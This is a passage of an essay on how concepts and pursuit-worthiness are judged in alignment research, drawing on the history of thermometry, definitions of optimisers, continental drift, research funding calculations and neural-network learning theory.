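The boiling point of water only just held up as a fixed temperature under this sort of scrutiny. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and the airless water then reached 112 °C before it boiled. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that ordinary water boiled at 101.2 °C in glass and at 100.0 °C in metal. Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam instead, and its temperature later proved to stay within a few tenths of a degree of 100 °C even when the water below was above 105 °C.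 But around 1880, John Aitken found that dust-free steam can cool below 100 °C without condensing, so the steam point had seemed fixed partly because the air on earth is dusty.

Even with two good fixed points, thermometers containing different fluids gave different readings between those points. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. Nobody could check which fluid expanded evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature.

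De Luc mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and expected the result to be halfway between, at 40 on his 80-degree scale. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, and he concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. The true temperature of the mixture was higher than De Luc's figure on the theory of heat that John Dalton favoured, and lower on a rival theory.

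In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agree with one another. A body cannot have two temperatures at once, so if they disagree, they cannot all be right. Mercury thermometers failed this test. According to the NYU notes, when an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. Regnault used air thermometers for high temperatures from then on.

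His test relied on almost no theory of heat, so Dalton and his rivals could all accept it. But passing it did not prove that air thermometers showed the true temperature. If two types of thermometer had passed and disagreed with each other, the test could not have shown which was right. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that one can always think of something else to vary, so Regnault had to judge when the agreement was good enough. He even used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to correct for a little air in its thin tubes, where the thermometers' errors hardly mattered.

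Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they cannot prove, use it to build a better one, and then use the new one to correct the old, without relying on any independent standard. A candidate standard can still fail along the way, as mercury did, so the process is not circular.

Alignment researchers could apply Regnault's test to their concepts almost unchanged. If two teams apply the same definition of a goal to the same network, using different data or different detectors, they should get the same answer. If they don't, their instrument has the same problem as the mercury thermometers, and arguing about what a goal truly is won't help until they fix it. Even if they agree, they may be measuring something other than a goal.

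### Frogs and brain scans

Philipp Haueis (2022) argues in *Exploratory Concept Formation and Tool Development in Neuroscience* that instruments and concepts also develop together in neuroscience. One of his cases is the "bug detector". Researchers had studied the frog's eye by shining small spots of light on it, assuming that the optic nerve transmits brightness point by point. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues instead showed frogs many kinds of objects, moving them with a magnet from behind a screen. They found nerve fibres that responded to small objects with a convex edge. The fibres did not respond without the convex shape, while size only affected the response. They fired strongly when a fly-sized object moved across a photograph of the frog's habitat, but did not fire when the experimenters moved the whole photograph.

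The team needed a new kind of electrode to record from these fibres. Electron microscopy had also shown that earlier counts of fibres in the nerve were too low by a factor of 30, so they knew there was something unexplained to look for. Six years earlier, Horace Barlow had used nearly the same name when he wrote of "fly detectors" in the frog's eye, but he had used spots of light and had not found the condition that mattered.

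Haueis proposes two tests for a concept of this kind. It should pick out a cause characteristic of the mechanism under study and apply beyond the experiment that produced it. "Bug detector" passes both, since the fibres help the frog catch prey and the idea led researchers to look for other "feature detectors" in many animals.

The "default mode network" passes only the second. The name refers to a set of brain areas that become less active when people work on a task. Researchers have connected it with daydreaming, memory, Alzheimer's disease and depression, but have not agreed on what those areas do. This is a reason not to judge fruitfulness by how many papers use a term. Dufay's idea of two electricities also spread quickly, but people could use his silk-thread test to find out which kind they were dealing with.

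### Defining an optimiser

Many arguments about the danger of AI concern optimisers, roughly systems that push the world toward some outcome. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, says that the field has no accepted formal definition and that people tend to feel they know an optimiser when they see one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed measuring an agent's optimisation by how unlikely it is that, without the agent, things would have turned out at least as well by the agent's preferences. If the chance is one in 1,024, the agent has in effect halved the possibilities ten times, or done ten bits of optimisation. Calculating this number requires knowing the agent's preferences and what would have happened otherwise.

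A related definition says that a system optimises for a goal if the goal is achieved more fully than it would be with the system missing or randomly scrambled. The alignment researcher Daniel Filan objected that a bottle cap would then be an optimiser. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so the cap would count as optimising for water in the bottle. His liver would likewise count as optimising for his bank balance, because he could not earn money without it.

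In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the definition also leaves out real optimisers. An example would be a robot that stacks boxes while a second waits to take over if the first stops. The boxes would still get stacked without the first robot, so by this definition that robot is not optimising for anything.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Because this definition depends on what happens inside the system, it excludes the bottle cap, which does no searching itself, though its designer did.

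The training algorithm of a neural network is an optimiser on this definition, and the trained network may be another, with an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues could therefore ask when training will produce such a network and what its objective will be. These questions are clearer than whether an AI system "wants" something. But answering them for a real network requires finding the search and the objective among its weights, and "explicitly represented" is not very exact. The definition may also exclude too much. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* applies it to evolution. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimiser, but it is hard to say where natural selection represents its objective.

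In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint instead defines an optimising *system*, which includes both the thing that optimises and the thing it optimises. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a much smaller set of target states, even if it is disturbed along the way.

His first example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It stores an estimate x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero at the right answer. Starting from 1, the estimate rises to 1.41421. If someone overwrites it with 5 while the program is running, it comes back down to the same value. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after a change like this.

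A tree that regrows from its stump is an optimising system too, and so is a building crew together with its site and materials. A satellite is not, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. The bottle cap does not qualify either, because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. Flint declines to say whether the liver is an optimiser. The person and the economy together form an optimising system, and he thinks asking whether the liver is the part that optimises is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

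One can use this definition to measure several properties of a system. Its robustness is how many kinds of disturbance it can absorb and how large they can be. Its retargetability is whether a microscopic change would give it a different target. Changing a few memory cells might send a robot to a new destination, but no such change will make a ball in a valley roll to a different place.

The ball also counts as an optimising system, which strikes many people as wrong. Dovetail accepts that result and says the more interesting optimisers are the ones we call agents. This may be a reasonable trade of similarity for fruitfulness, like the zoologists' decision about whales, but only if the concept proves fruitful. Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to an "attractor" in the mathematics of dynamical systems. Researchers can therefore borrow existing theorems, but it isn't clear how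 many new ones the definition has led to. The definition also excludes a program that finds the same answer by algebra in a single step, since there is no path to disturb. And because it describes only what a whole system tends to do, a developer cannot use it to tell whether a model is aiming at an outcome or just happens to bring it about.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a much narrower definition in order to prove things. Its "Boltzmann optimizer" makes high-scoring outcomes more probable. In the usual form of such a rule, an outcome x that starts with probability p₀(x) and has value V(x) ends up with a probability proportional to

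p₀(x) · e^(βV(x))

where β is the optimising power. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely and have values of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With β = 0 nothing changes. With β = 1 the best outcome has a probability of about 64 percent, and with β = 10 it is almost certain.

If the values in V differ from what people value, one can prove what happens to human value as β grows without limit. The paper calls V catastrophic if expected human value ends up below a chosen level for every optimiser. It notes that this is a strong requirement, since some value functions do harm with certain optimisers and good with others. But nobody can use the paper's definition of an optimiser to look at a trained network and decide whether it is one.

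Carnap allowed different explications of one concept for different purposes, so he would not have asked which of these definitions is correct. Hubinger and colleagues' definition suits questions about what training produces, Flint's suits experiments that disturb a system, and the Boltzmann optimiser suits proofs. It is a mistake to prove a result using one definition and then claim that it holds for another without showing that it does.

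### How formalisation misleads

Researchers can end up studying a definition that is easy to work with instead of the thing they wanted to understand. A theorem about Boltzmann optimisers applies to an AI system only if the system shifts probabilities in roughly the way a Boltzmann optimiser does, and showing this takes separate evidence. Researchers trained in mathematics may be slow to look for that evidence, because proving another theorem also feels like progress.

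Formalisation also loses content. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace an example in ancient Greek logic. Debaters in Plato's Academy argued by analogy and example as well as by strict deduction. Aristotle's definition of a deductive argument excluded analogy and example, and his formal system covered only arguments with two premises of forms such as "All A are B". The loss may be worth it. The economist Orley Ashenfelter predicted the later prices of young Bordeaux wines from just the summer temperature, the rain at harvest and the rain of the previous winter. His formula was more accurate than predictions based on expert opinion, though it left out the taste of the wine. Ashenfelter could test his formula against the prices the wines later sold for, but there is no similar data for testing a formal definition of "optimiser".

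The third danger is precision about the wrong thing. De Luc gave his results to a tenth of a degree, but their accuracy as a measure of true temperature depended on an assumption about water that he had not tested, and a reader could not tell this from the decimals.

Still, a failed formalisation can be useful, because it may expose an assumption that nobody had noticed. De Luc had to make a definite assumption about water to calculate his table, so Dalton could say exactly what he doubted. The bottle cap example showed that making an outcome more likely is not enough to make something an optimiser, but people could see this only after someone had written down a definition under which it was enough.

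Flint's square-root program is another example. Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number. But if the program as printed starts at −1, it settles on minus the square root of 2. If it starts at 0, it stops at once because the slope there is zero, and if it starts at 100, it overshoots by more at every step. The range of starting points that lead to the target is therefore much smaller than he says. A reader can find this mistake by working through the program by hand, but it is hard to see how one would find it in the sentence "optimisers reliably reach their goals".

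This defence of formalisation depends on people checking a definition after its author has moved on, and finding a flaw can take decades. Dalton published his objection in 1808, thirty-six years after De Luc's book.

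## How can an idea be worth pursuing before there is reason to believe it?

Funders and researchers have to choose between ideas long before anyone has finished checking them. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued that this choice can be rational because pursuing a theory and accepting it are different decisions. To accept a theory, in his sense, is to treat it as if it were true, as doctors do when they rely on a theory of how a drug works to decide that a volunteer can safely take it. To pursue a theory is to develop it, apply it to new cases and look for ways to test it. A scientist can do this while thinking the theory is probably false.

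Laudan needed the distinction to explain how new theories get started. A new theory nearly always has less evidence behind it than the established one, since few people have worked on it. If scientists worked only on the theories they had most reason to believe, no new theory could catch up. He also noticed that scientists sometimes work in two rival traditions at once, which would be odd if working on a theory meant believing it.

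A toy model can be worth pursuing even when nobody would accept it as true. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, mention Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households on a grid move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Sharply divided neighbourhoods appear even when every household would be content to live in a mixed one. Real families don't move around on a grid, so nobody would accept the model as a description of a city, but it was well worth studying.

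### Rates, programmes and early signs

Laudan argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, but that it is always rational to pursue a theory that is solving problems faster than its rivals. Suppose chemists have solved 200 problems with an old theory, but only two of those in the last five years. With a new theory they have solved ten, eight of them in the same five years. They should keep relying on the old theory, and some of them should work on the new one.

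But the rate at which researchers solve problems depends on how many of them are working on the theory. Duerr and Fischer give the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists made rapid progress with it for about a decade after 1915, but from about 1925 to 1955 most of them worked on other things and the subject stagnated, before a strong revival. If a theory needs a high rate to be worth pursuing, general relativity was not worth pursuing in 1940, even though its main weakness was that so few people were pursuing it. One could count solutions per researcher instead, but with only a handful of researchers, a single good year would change the figure too much. An idea that nobody has worked on has no rate at all. And people can only count solved problems if they agree on what the problems are, and a field without shared concepts lacks that agreement.

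Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, judged whole research programmes. In his account, a programme has a core that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by assumptions that they may change when a prediction fails. It also has a "positive heuristic", a set of hints about what to work on next. He called a programme progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only accommodate results its members already have.

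In the 1840s, for example, astronomers saw that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. They kept Newton's laws, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 found Neptune close to its calculated position. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. The two proposals were so alike that an astronomer in 1860 could hardly have known that the second would fail.

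Lakatos therefore declined to say when scientists should give up. He thought they could rationally stay with a degenerating programme and hope for a comeback, as long as they admitted how badly it was doing. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit rules nothing out, since anyone who is allowed to wait can always wait longer. I think the distinction is still useful for a project that has been running for some years, because we can ask whether the last change of assumptions let the researchers predict anything or only explained away a failure. It is little help with a proposal that has no history.

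In the 1990s, Laurie Anne Whitt proposed that an idea is worth pursuing if it is empirically fertile and conceptually viable, and she counted a theory's analogies and experimental strategies among the early signs of promise. A good analogy suggests which problems to try first and how to solve them. In 1842, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, pointed out that the mathematics of heat flowing through a solid also describes electric forces, so physicists could reuse solutions they had already worked out for heat. An experimental strategy gives similar guidance in the laboratory.

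Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, complains that Whitt left it unclear what makes an experimental strategy good. Fischer's answer depends on the type of experiment. A test of a hypothesis is worth doing if the hypothesis matters, the test will give a clear verdict and the cost is reasonable. Exploration is worth doing if the cost is reasonable, there is some reason to expect something interesting in the range the researchers will survey, and the equipment is versatile enough to cover that range and be adapted as they learn. A reviewer who asks every project for a clear verdict will therefore turn down nearly all exploratory work, good or bad.

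### Worth pursuing for whom, and at what cost?

In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* (2012), Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer say that it is rational for Y to pursue X exactly when doing so helps to achieve a set of goals Z. X might be a theory, a supposed object such as the atom, or a technology. Y might be one scientist or a community. Z might be limited to knowledge or also include social and ethical aims.

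Some disagreements about whether an idea is worth pursuing disappear once people specify who would pursue it and for what goals. An idea that is unlikely to work may be a bad choice for a student who needs a job in three years, but a good one for a field of a thousand researchers, which can spare five of them to try it. The goals have to belong to whoever would pursue the idea. A funder who wants safer AI systems within ten years may have a good reason not to pay for work on a question that a theorist pursues out of curiosity, but the funder's goal gives the theorist no reason to drop the question.

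"Worth pursuing" can also mean better than the alternatives or good enough. Comparing ideas one at a time may mislead. Suppose a funder has 10 million dollars and three proposals. A and C are the most promising, and B is somewhat less so. C would cost the full 10 million, while A and B would cost 5 million each. C ranks above B, but funding A and B together may be better than funding C alone. Sometimes ideas can't be ranked, as when one would explain more, the other is easier to test, and nobody can say which matters more.

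All this is useful, but it doesn't explain how anyone could tell in advance that an idea will serve the goals. Duerr and Fischer try to answer that with what they call a virtue-economic account. They weigh the prospect that an idea will come to have the virtues scientists value in a theory, including fit with the evidence, explanatory power, consistency, coherence with other knowledge, simplicity, fertility, and the ability to connect phenomena that had seemed unrelated, against what it takes to pursue the idea, which is mainly mental effort. An idea takes less effort to work on if it is simple or familiar, resembles something people already understand, or comes with plenty of hints about what to do next.

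Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a virtue such as simplicity is evidence of truth, since the world may not be simple. Duerr and Fischer argue that simplicity is a reason to try an idea early whether or not simple ideas are more often true, because a simple idea takes less effort to work out.

They offer no formula for weighing the virtues, and rely on the judgement of someone who knows the science and has no personal stake in the outcome. To keep that judgement from being arbitrary, they ask the evaluator to compare the chosen weights with past work the evaluator considers outstanding and with a general view of what science is for, and to adjust all three until they are consistent. For example, someone who claims that simplicity outweighs everything else but admires modern particle physics would have to reconsider, because that theory contains at least nineteen constants that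 physicists can measure but not explain.

Two careful evaluators may still disagree, and Duerr and Fischer welcome this, because a field is safer if its members pursue several ideas. But this means the account gives a funder considerations to weigh, not a conclusion. I also suspect it favours ideas close to what people already think. Familiarity, coherence with established knowledge and resemblance to known cases all count in an idea's favour, and work meant to replace current concepts will tend to lack all three. Their absence would have counted heavily against Faraday's lines of force in 1840.

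An expensive project is easier to justify when any outcome would be informative. Physicists argued for the Large Hadron Collider on the grounds that they would learn a great deal whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Exploratory theorists can rarely promise that a negative result will be so informative. If a year of work on what it means for a network to have a goal produces nothing, it may be unclear whether the concept is hopeless or the researchers went about it badly.

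### The case of continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single land mass and then drifted apart. Most geologists rejected this idea until the 1960s, when studies of the ocean floor showed that new floor forms along mid-ocean ridges and moves outward. Wegener had thought that the continents pushed through the ocean floor, but according to the theory that followed, plate tectonics, the earth's outer shell consists of large plates, many of which carry both continent and ocean floor.

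In *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, Fano and Macchia review the evidence that geologists had by about 1930. Rocks and fossils typical of cold climates had turned up in places that are now temperate, and vice versa. Fossils on continents separated by oceans were strikingly similar, and mountain belts on the two sides of the Atlantic matched. The main rival theories had serious problems. One held that the earth's surface had wrinkled into mountains as the planet cooled and shrank, but radioactive rocks turned out to supply heat of their own. To explain the similar fossils, some geologists proposed long land bridges that had since sunk. The fossils were their only evidence for these bridges, which would have been made of rock too light to sink into the ocean floor.

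Wegener's critics were often harsh. Philip Lake wrote in a 1922 review, reprinted in part in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". The usual explanation for the rejection is that Wegener had no convincing account of what moved the continents. Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, disputes both this explanation and the claim that the time was not ripe. The American geologist Reginald Daly was already complaining in 1921 that his field had no decent theory of how mountains form. Another American, Chester Longwell, wrote in 1926 that drift in its general form "promises a solution of certain troublesome enigmas", which one can say of a theory without accepting it.

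Fano and Macchia estimate that each of the three kinds of evidence had a probability of about 0.9 if the continents had moved and 0.1 if they had not. Each kind then multiplies the odds on drift by 9, and if the three are independent, together they multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. A geologist who initially gave drift one chance in a thousand would now give it about 42 percent. Fano and Macchia also weigh other evidence, and they conclude that geologists could rationally have accepted drift and that rejecting it was not rational.

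I am less sure, because the result depends heavily on the estimates. A geologist who thought land bridges explained the fossils equally well would replace the first 9 with a 1. If he also thought the evidence from climate and rocks each favoured drift by 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, the odds would rise only ninefold, to a probability of about 1 percent. He would have been right not to accept drift, but even a 1 percent chance of overturning geology could justify an inexpensive investigation.

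The criteria for pursuit mostly favour continental drift in the 1920s. Wegener offered a single solution to several problems that geologists already recognized, which suggests a high rate of progress on Laudan's test, though opponents would have denied that he had solved anything. The rival explanation, sunken land bridges, looks like a degenerating move by Lakatos's standard. Drift also predicted something new, that the continents are still moving. But Wegener's figures had Greenland moving away from Europe at tens of metres a year, roughly a thousand times too fast, and later measurements found no such movement.

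Continental drift also showed Whitt's signs. Geologists already accepted that continents float on denser material that yields slowly and can rise and sink in it, so it was natural to ask whether continents could also move sideways. There was also an obvious way to investigate. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for the South African geologist Alexander du Toit to travel to South America and compare its rocks with those he knew at home. He found many close matches and became one of the leading advocates of drift. Most American geologists did not believe in drift, but the grant was modest and nobody at the Carnegie had to believe in it to fund the trip.

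In *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach*, Šešelja judges continental drift by its explanations, its links with other knowledge and its programme for dealing with open problems. She finds that it improved during the 1920s and 1930s, including on the question of what moved the continents, and that geologists were wrong to dismiss it as not worth pursuing. She also gives a general reason to pursue theories that nobody accepts yet. If an accepted theory fails, scientists are much better off when someone has already developed an alternative. Geologists already had drift as an alternative when the evidence from the ocean floor arrived.

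Duerr and Fischer's virtue-economic account is less decisive about continental drift. Thagard and Nowak (1988), in *The Explanatory Coherence of Continental Drift*, argue that Wegener's hypotheses fitted together very well from his own point of view but clashed with much that his opponents took to be known. Evaluators could have ranked drift low if they gave great weight to coherence with established geology, or high if they cared more about connecting separate phenomena. Duerr and Fischer's rules would not obviously exclude either ranking.

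Drift does well on most of the criteria, but this is weak evidence that they work, since we chose the case knowing how it ended. A better check is whether an idea that failed would have done badly on them. A few geologists who believed that the continents had moved apart attributed this to an expanding earth. Their idea also explained why the continents fit together and why their fossils match, and it also lacked a convincing cause. Plate tectonics displaced it, but for decades it would have done fairly well on several of the criteria.

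### Can any criterion hold in general?

Drawing on Feyerabend, the philosopher of science Jamie Shaw argued in 2022 that not even a minimal criterion can identify in advance which ideas are worth pursuing. His objection is that people have to apply such criteria using what they currently know, and pursuing an idea can change what they know. If he is right, we can tell only in retrospect which ideas were worth pursuing. The essay *What Should We Do in Science?* discusses his argument at length and reproduces his list of seven proposed criteria, including those of Whitt and of Šešelja and colleagues.

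Feyerabend's favourite case was Galileo. People in Galileo's time argued that the earth must be at rest because a stone dropped from a tower lands at the foot of the tower. If the earth moved, they reasoned, the tower would move on while the stone was falling. Given the physics of the day, this was a good argument. The idea of a moving earth seemed to fail about the weakest test one could set, agreement with plain observation. Galileo replied with a different physics, in which the stone already shares the earth's motion when it is dropped and keeps that motion while falling. If scholars had used the old physics to decide whether his idea deserved work, nobody would have done the work that showed the old physics was wrong.

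Shaw still thinks that criteria can make research more efficient in some contexts, and that people can predict the course of science with some success in some areas. Trials of a known drug against a closely related disease are probably one such area, because their results are unlikely to change anyone's idea of what a trial is or what counts as a cure. Deconfusion is at the opposite extreme, because its purpose is to change the concepts people would use to judge it. In an earlier paper, Shaw proposed distributing research money by lottery.

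*What Should We Do in Science?* argues that we can judge a project without predicting its result. Nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but we can estimate whether an expensive experiment is good enough to find out. This argument is fair when the question is clear, but it works less well when the question is confused. For example, an estimate of the chance of finding the value of infinity minus infinity would have been worthless.

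I think a stronger reply is that Galileo's case shows that a sensible criterion can reject an excellent idea, but not how often this happens. A criterion that is wrong a quarter of the time may still be much better than a lottery, and even a lottery needs someone to decide who can enter. But Shaw's argument gives us reason to doubt that anyone knows how often the criteria fail when the concepts themselves are in question. How much this matters depends partly on how much a funder has to commit at the start.

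### Paying in stages

In *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, Penn and Bauer (2025) recommend that funders judge a project by how it responds to new results, and adjust their support over time instead of giving a single verdict. A small calculation shows what a funder might gain from this and what could go wrong.

Suppose a group wants to work out what it means for a network to have a goal. Stage one costs 1 unit of money and has a 10 percent chance of producing a usable concept. In stage two, which costs 5, engineers try to build a detector based on the concept. If the concept is usable, they have a 30 percent chance of a result worth 100. If it isn't, they get nothing. The chance that both stages succeed is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent, so the expected gain before costs is 3.

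A funder who commits to both stages at once spends 6 and loses 3 on average. With the same project, the funder could instead wait until stage one ends and continue only if the concept is usable. Stage two would then go ahead one time in ten, which lowers its expected cost to 0.5. The expected total cost would be 1.5, and the funder would gain 1.5 on average.

But this assumes that reviewers can recognize a usable concept. If they pass every usable concept and also half of the failures, stage two goes ahead 55 percent of the time (10 percent plus half of 90 percent), and its expected cost is 2.75.

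| Funder's policy | Chance of paying for stage two | Expected cost | Expected gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to both stages | 100% | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Continue only after a true success | 10% | 1.5 | 3 | +1.5 |
| Continue after every success and half the failures | 55% | 3.75 | 3 | −0.75 |
| Toss a coin after stage one | 50% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −2 |

More generally, let s be the share of usable concepts that reviewers pass, and f the share of failures that they pass. Then

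net = 2.5s − 4.5f − 1

Stage one costs 1 per project, whatever the outcome. Passing a usable concept gains 30 − 5 = 25 on average, and one project in ten has such a concept, so passing all of them gains 2.5 per project started. Passing a failure loses 5, and nine projects in ten are failures, so passing all of them loses 4.5 per project started. Reviewers who never miss a usable concept can therefore pass at most a third of the failures before the funder loses money. Reviewers who never pass a failure can miss up to 60 percent of the usable concepts before the funder loses money. With these numbers, stopping failures is more important than catching every success because there are so many more failures.

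The case for funding exploratory work can depend on how well early signs predict which projects will succeed, even when everyone agrees on how valuable success would be. Studies of grant review give some evidence on how well reviewers make such predictions, though mostly for more ordinary research.

A reviewer who is fairly sure that a concept will fail may still be right to recommend going on to stage two. That stage costs 5 and brings in 30 on average if the concept is usable, so it is worth doing whenever the chance that the concept is usable is above one in six. In the third row of the table, about 18 percent of the concepts that pass are usable. Continuing with them is just worth it, but the small gain from stage two does not cover the cost of stage one.

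These numbers are invented, and for real exploratory work nobody could defend a figure like 10 percent with much confidence. The example also treats failure as worthless. A failed first stage may still train researchers, produce a useful technique or show others which approach to avoid, and if such benefits are worth more than 0.75 on average, even the third policy has a positive expected return. On the other hand, the example leaves out the cost of the review and the other projects the money could have supported. It assumes that a concept is either usable or not, though most are probably usable only for some purposes. It also takes the researchers' behaviour as fixed, although people who know what reviewers look for may work on producing those signs instead of the concept.

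For this kind of work, the most serious thing the example leaves out may be time. In the example, a usable concept exists by the end of stage one, and reviewers only have to notice it. Geologists waited about fifty years for the evidence that persuaded them of continental drift, and a reviewer in 1940 could easily have judged the idea a failure. If reviewers recognize only 30 percent of the usable concepts by the deadline, the net is −0.25 even if they never mistake a failure for a success. The funder could set a later deadline, but then stage one would cost more than 1.

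## What counts as progress in a theory of how neural networks learn?

Testing an idea about how neural networks learn often takes only an afternoon, because small networks train quickly. Geologists had to wait decades to test continental drift. If exploratory theory can show early progress in any field, it should be able to in the study of how networks learn.

Simon and colleagues argue that it has. In April 2026 they made the case that a theory of the training process is emerging, and they proposed calling it "learning mechanics". Like the mechanics of gases, it would predict averages over many weights and examples, and ignore the path of any single weight. They offer five kinds of evidence:

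1. Researchers can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly.
2. Large networks become easier to describe in certain limits, such as infinite width.
3. Some measurements on real networks obey simple laws. For example, a language model's loss falls as a power of its size, its data and the computation spent on it.
4. Theorists can explain how some of the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, affect the result.
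5. Networks with different designs often behave alike. Two kinds of image generator, given the same random noise, can produce nearly identical pictures.

This evidence includes different achievements that are easy to confuse. A theory may explain a known result or predict a new one, and it may do either without helping developers understand the properties that matter for alignment, such as a network's goals and how it will act in situations that did not occur in training.

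Research on the "edge of stability" shows what an explanation looks like. Take a single weight θ with loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature (how sharply the loss bends). Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, that factor is below −1, so the weight swings from side to side by more each time. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks using all the training data at every step and found that the largest curvature rose to about 2/η, then hovered there. Theorists later worked out that it stays there because the swings push the weights toward flatter regions. They can so far explain why the curvature rises in the first place only in simplified networks.

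Simon and colleagues also want a finished theory to be fundamental (derived from the training rule), mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble (explicit about where it breaks down). A funder cannot hold a young theory to all seven, but can expect it to be predictive and humble from the first paper, since even a small result can include a number to check and a statement of the cases it leaves out.

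### Why strong patterns come first

The simplest solvable case is a linear network, in which each layer only multiplies and adds. Two such layers can represent only what one layer can, but they learn differently. Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved this case in 2014.

Start with one input x and one weight in each layer, a and b, so that the output is abx. Suppose the right answer is sx, where s is the strength of the pattern in the data. Write u = ab for what the network has learned so far, and let the loss be ½(s − u)². With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

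da/dt = b(s − u) and db/dt = a(s − u)

Each weight's rate of change depends on the size of the other weight. If the two start out equal, it follows that

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor s − u is what the network still has to learn, and the factor u is what it has learned already. Learning is therefore slow at first, when u is tiny, then speeds up, and slows again as u approaches s. In the early stage u grows like e^(2st), so a stronger pattern grows at a faster rate. Starting from a small value u₀, the network has learned half the pattern at time

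t = (1/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, and a pattern twice as strong takes a little over half as long. The learning time depends on strength because the network has two layers. With a single layer, the rate would be just s − u, and a network starting from zero would be halfway through learning every pattern at the same moment, regardless of strength.

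With many inputs and outputs, if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the patterns in the data, the same equation holds separately for each pattern. Suppose a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the canary and the salmon move, the oak and the rose have roots, and each has one property of its own, such as flying. The strongest pattern is what all four have in common, with a strength of √7, or about 2.65. The contrast between animals and plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.73, and the contrasts within each pair have a strength of 1. Starting from u₀ = 0.001, the network reaches half of these strengths at times 1.5, 2.2 and 3.5. A smaller u₀ separates the stages further, so that for a period between the second and third stages the network gives the same outputs for the canary and the salmon, including one half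 for "flies".

The calculation explains why the loss can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, and it fits the common observation that networks learn simple rules before complicated ones. It is less clear how far the calculation applies to a language model. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the solvable models with nonlinear units each capture only part of realistic learning, and that nobody has a framework that unifies them. Strength in this sense also measures how much of the data a pattern accounts for, not how important the pattern is, so a network may learn a rare exception last even if its developers care about it most.

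### A rule that developers use

Companies can't afford to try twenty learning rates on their largest models, so they would like to tune a small model and use the same learning rate on the large one. In the usual setup this fails, because the best learning rate falls as networks get wider.

A rough calculation shows why. A unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. When the weights are random, as at the start of training, these terms partly cancel, so their sum grows only like √n. But a training step moves all n weights so that they push the output the same way, and the resulting change grows in proportion to n. With the optimisers used for most language models, each step moves each weight by about the learning rate. A layer 16 times as wide will therefore change its output about 16 times as much per step, unless one divides its learning rate by 16.

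Greg Yang and colleagues worked out the corresponding rule for whole networks. They wrote each setting as a constant multiplied by a power of the width, and asked which powers give sensible training as the width grows without limit. They found only two kinds of sensible training, one in which the network's internal representations stay fixed and one in which they keep changing. The second choice, known as μP, implies that the best constant should be about the same at every width. In transformers, the design behind language models, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant across widths, so developers can tune a narrow model and use the result for a wide one.

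People tested this prediction and then used it, though the theory describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why the rule works so well at ordinary widths. *Quick Paper Review*, an online response to Simon and colleagues, treats the prediction as the exception in a field that the reviewer thinks has mostly "retrodicted" known phenomena. The reviewer adds that people can also find such scaling rules by trial and error or from a toy model much like the sum above.

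A few days later the same reviewer partly recanted, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The reviewer had credited μP to one brilliant individual, but on rereading the literature found that Yang had built on earlier work about how signals travel through untrained networks. μP therefore came out of a tradition in which results accumulated, which is better evidence for funding the next piece of theory than a stroke of genius would be. Someone reviewing only the early papers on untrained networks would have had trouble foreseeing μP.

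The μP rule does little for alignment. When a reader said it did not look like a route to safety-relevant understanding, the reviewer agreed. μP shows that theory of this kind can have practical results, and the first such result made large models easier to train.

### Can there be such a theory?

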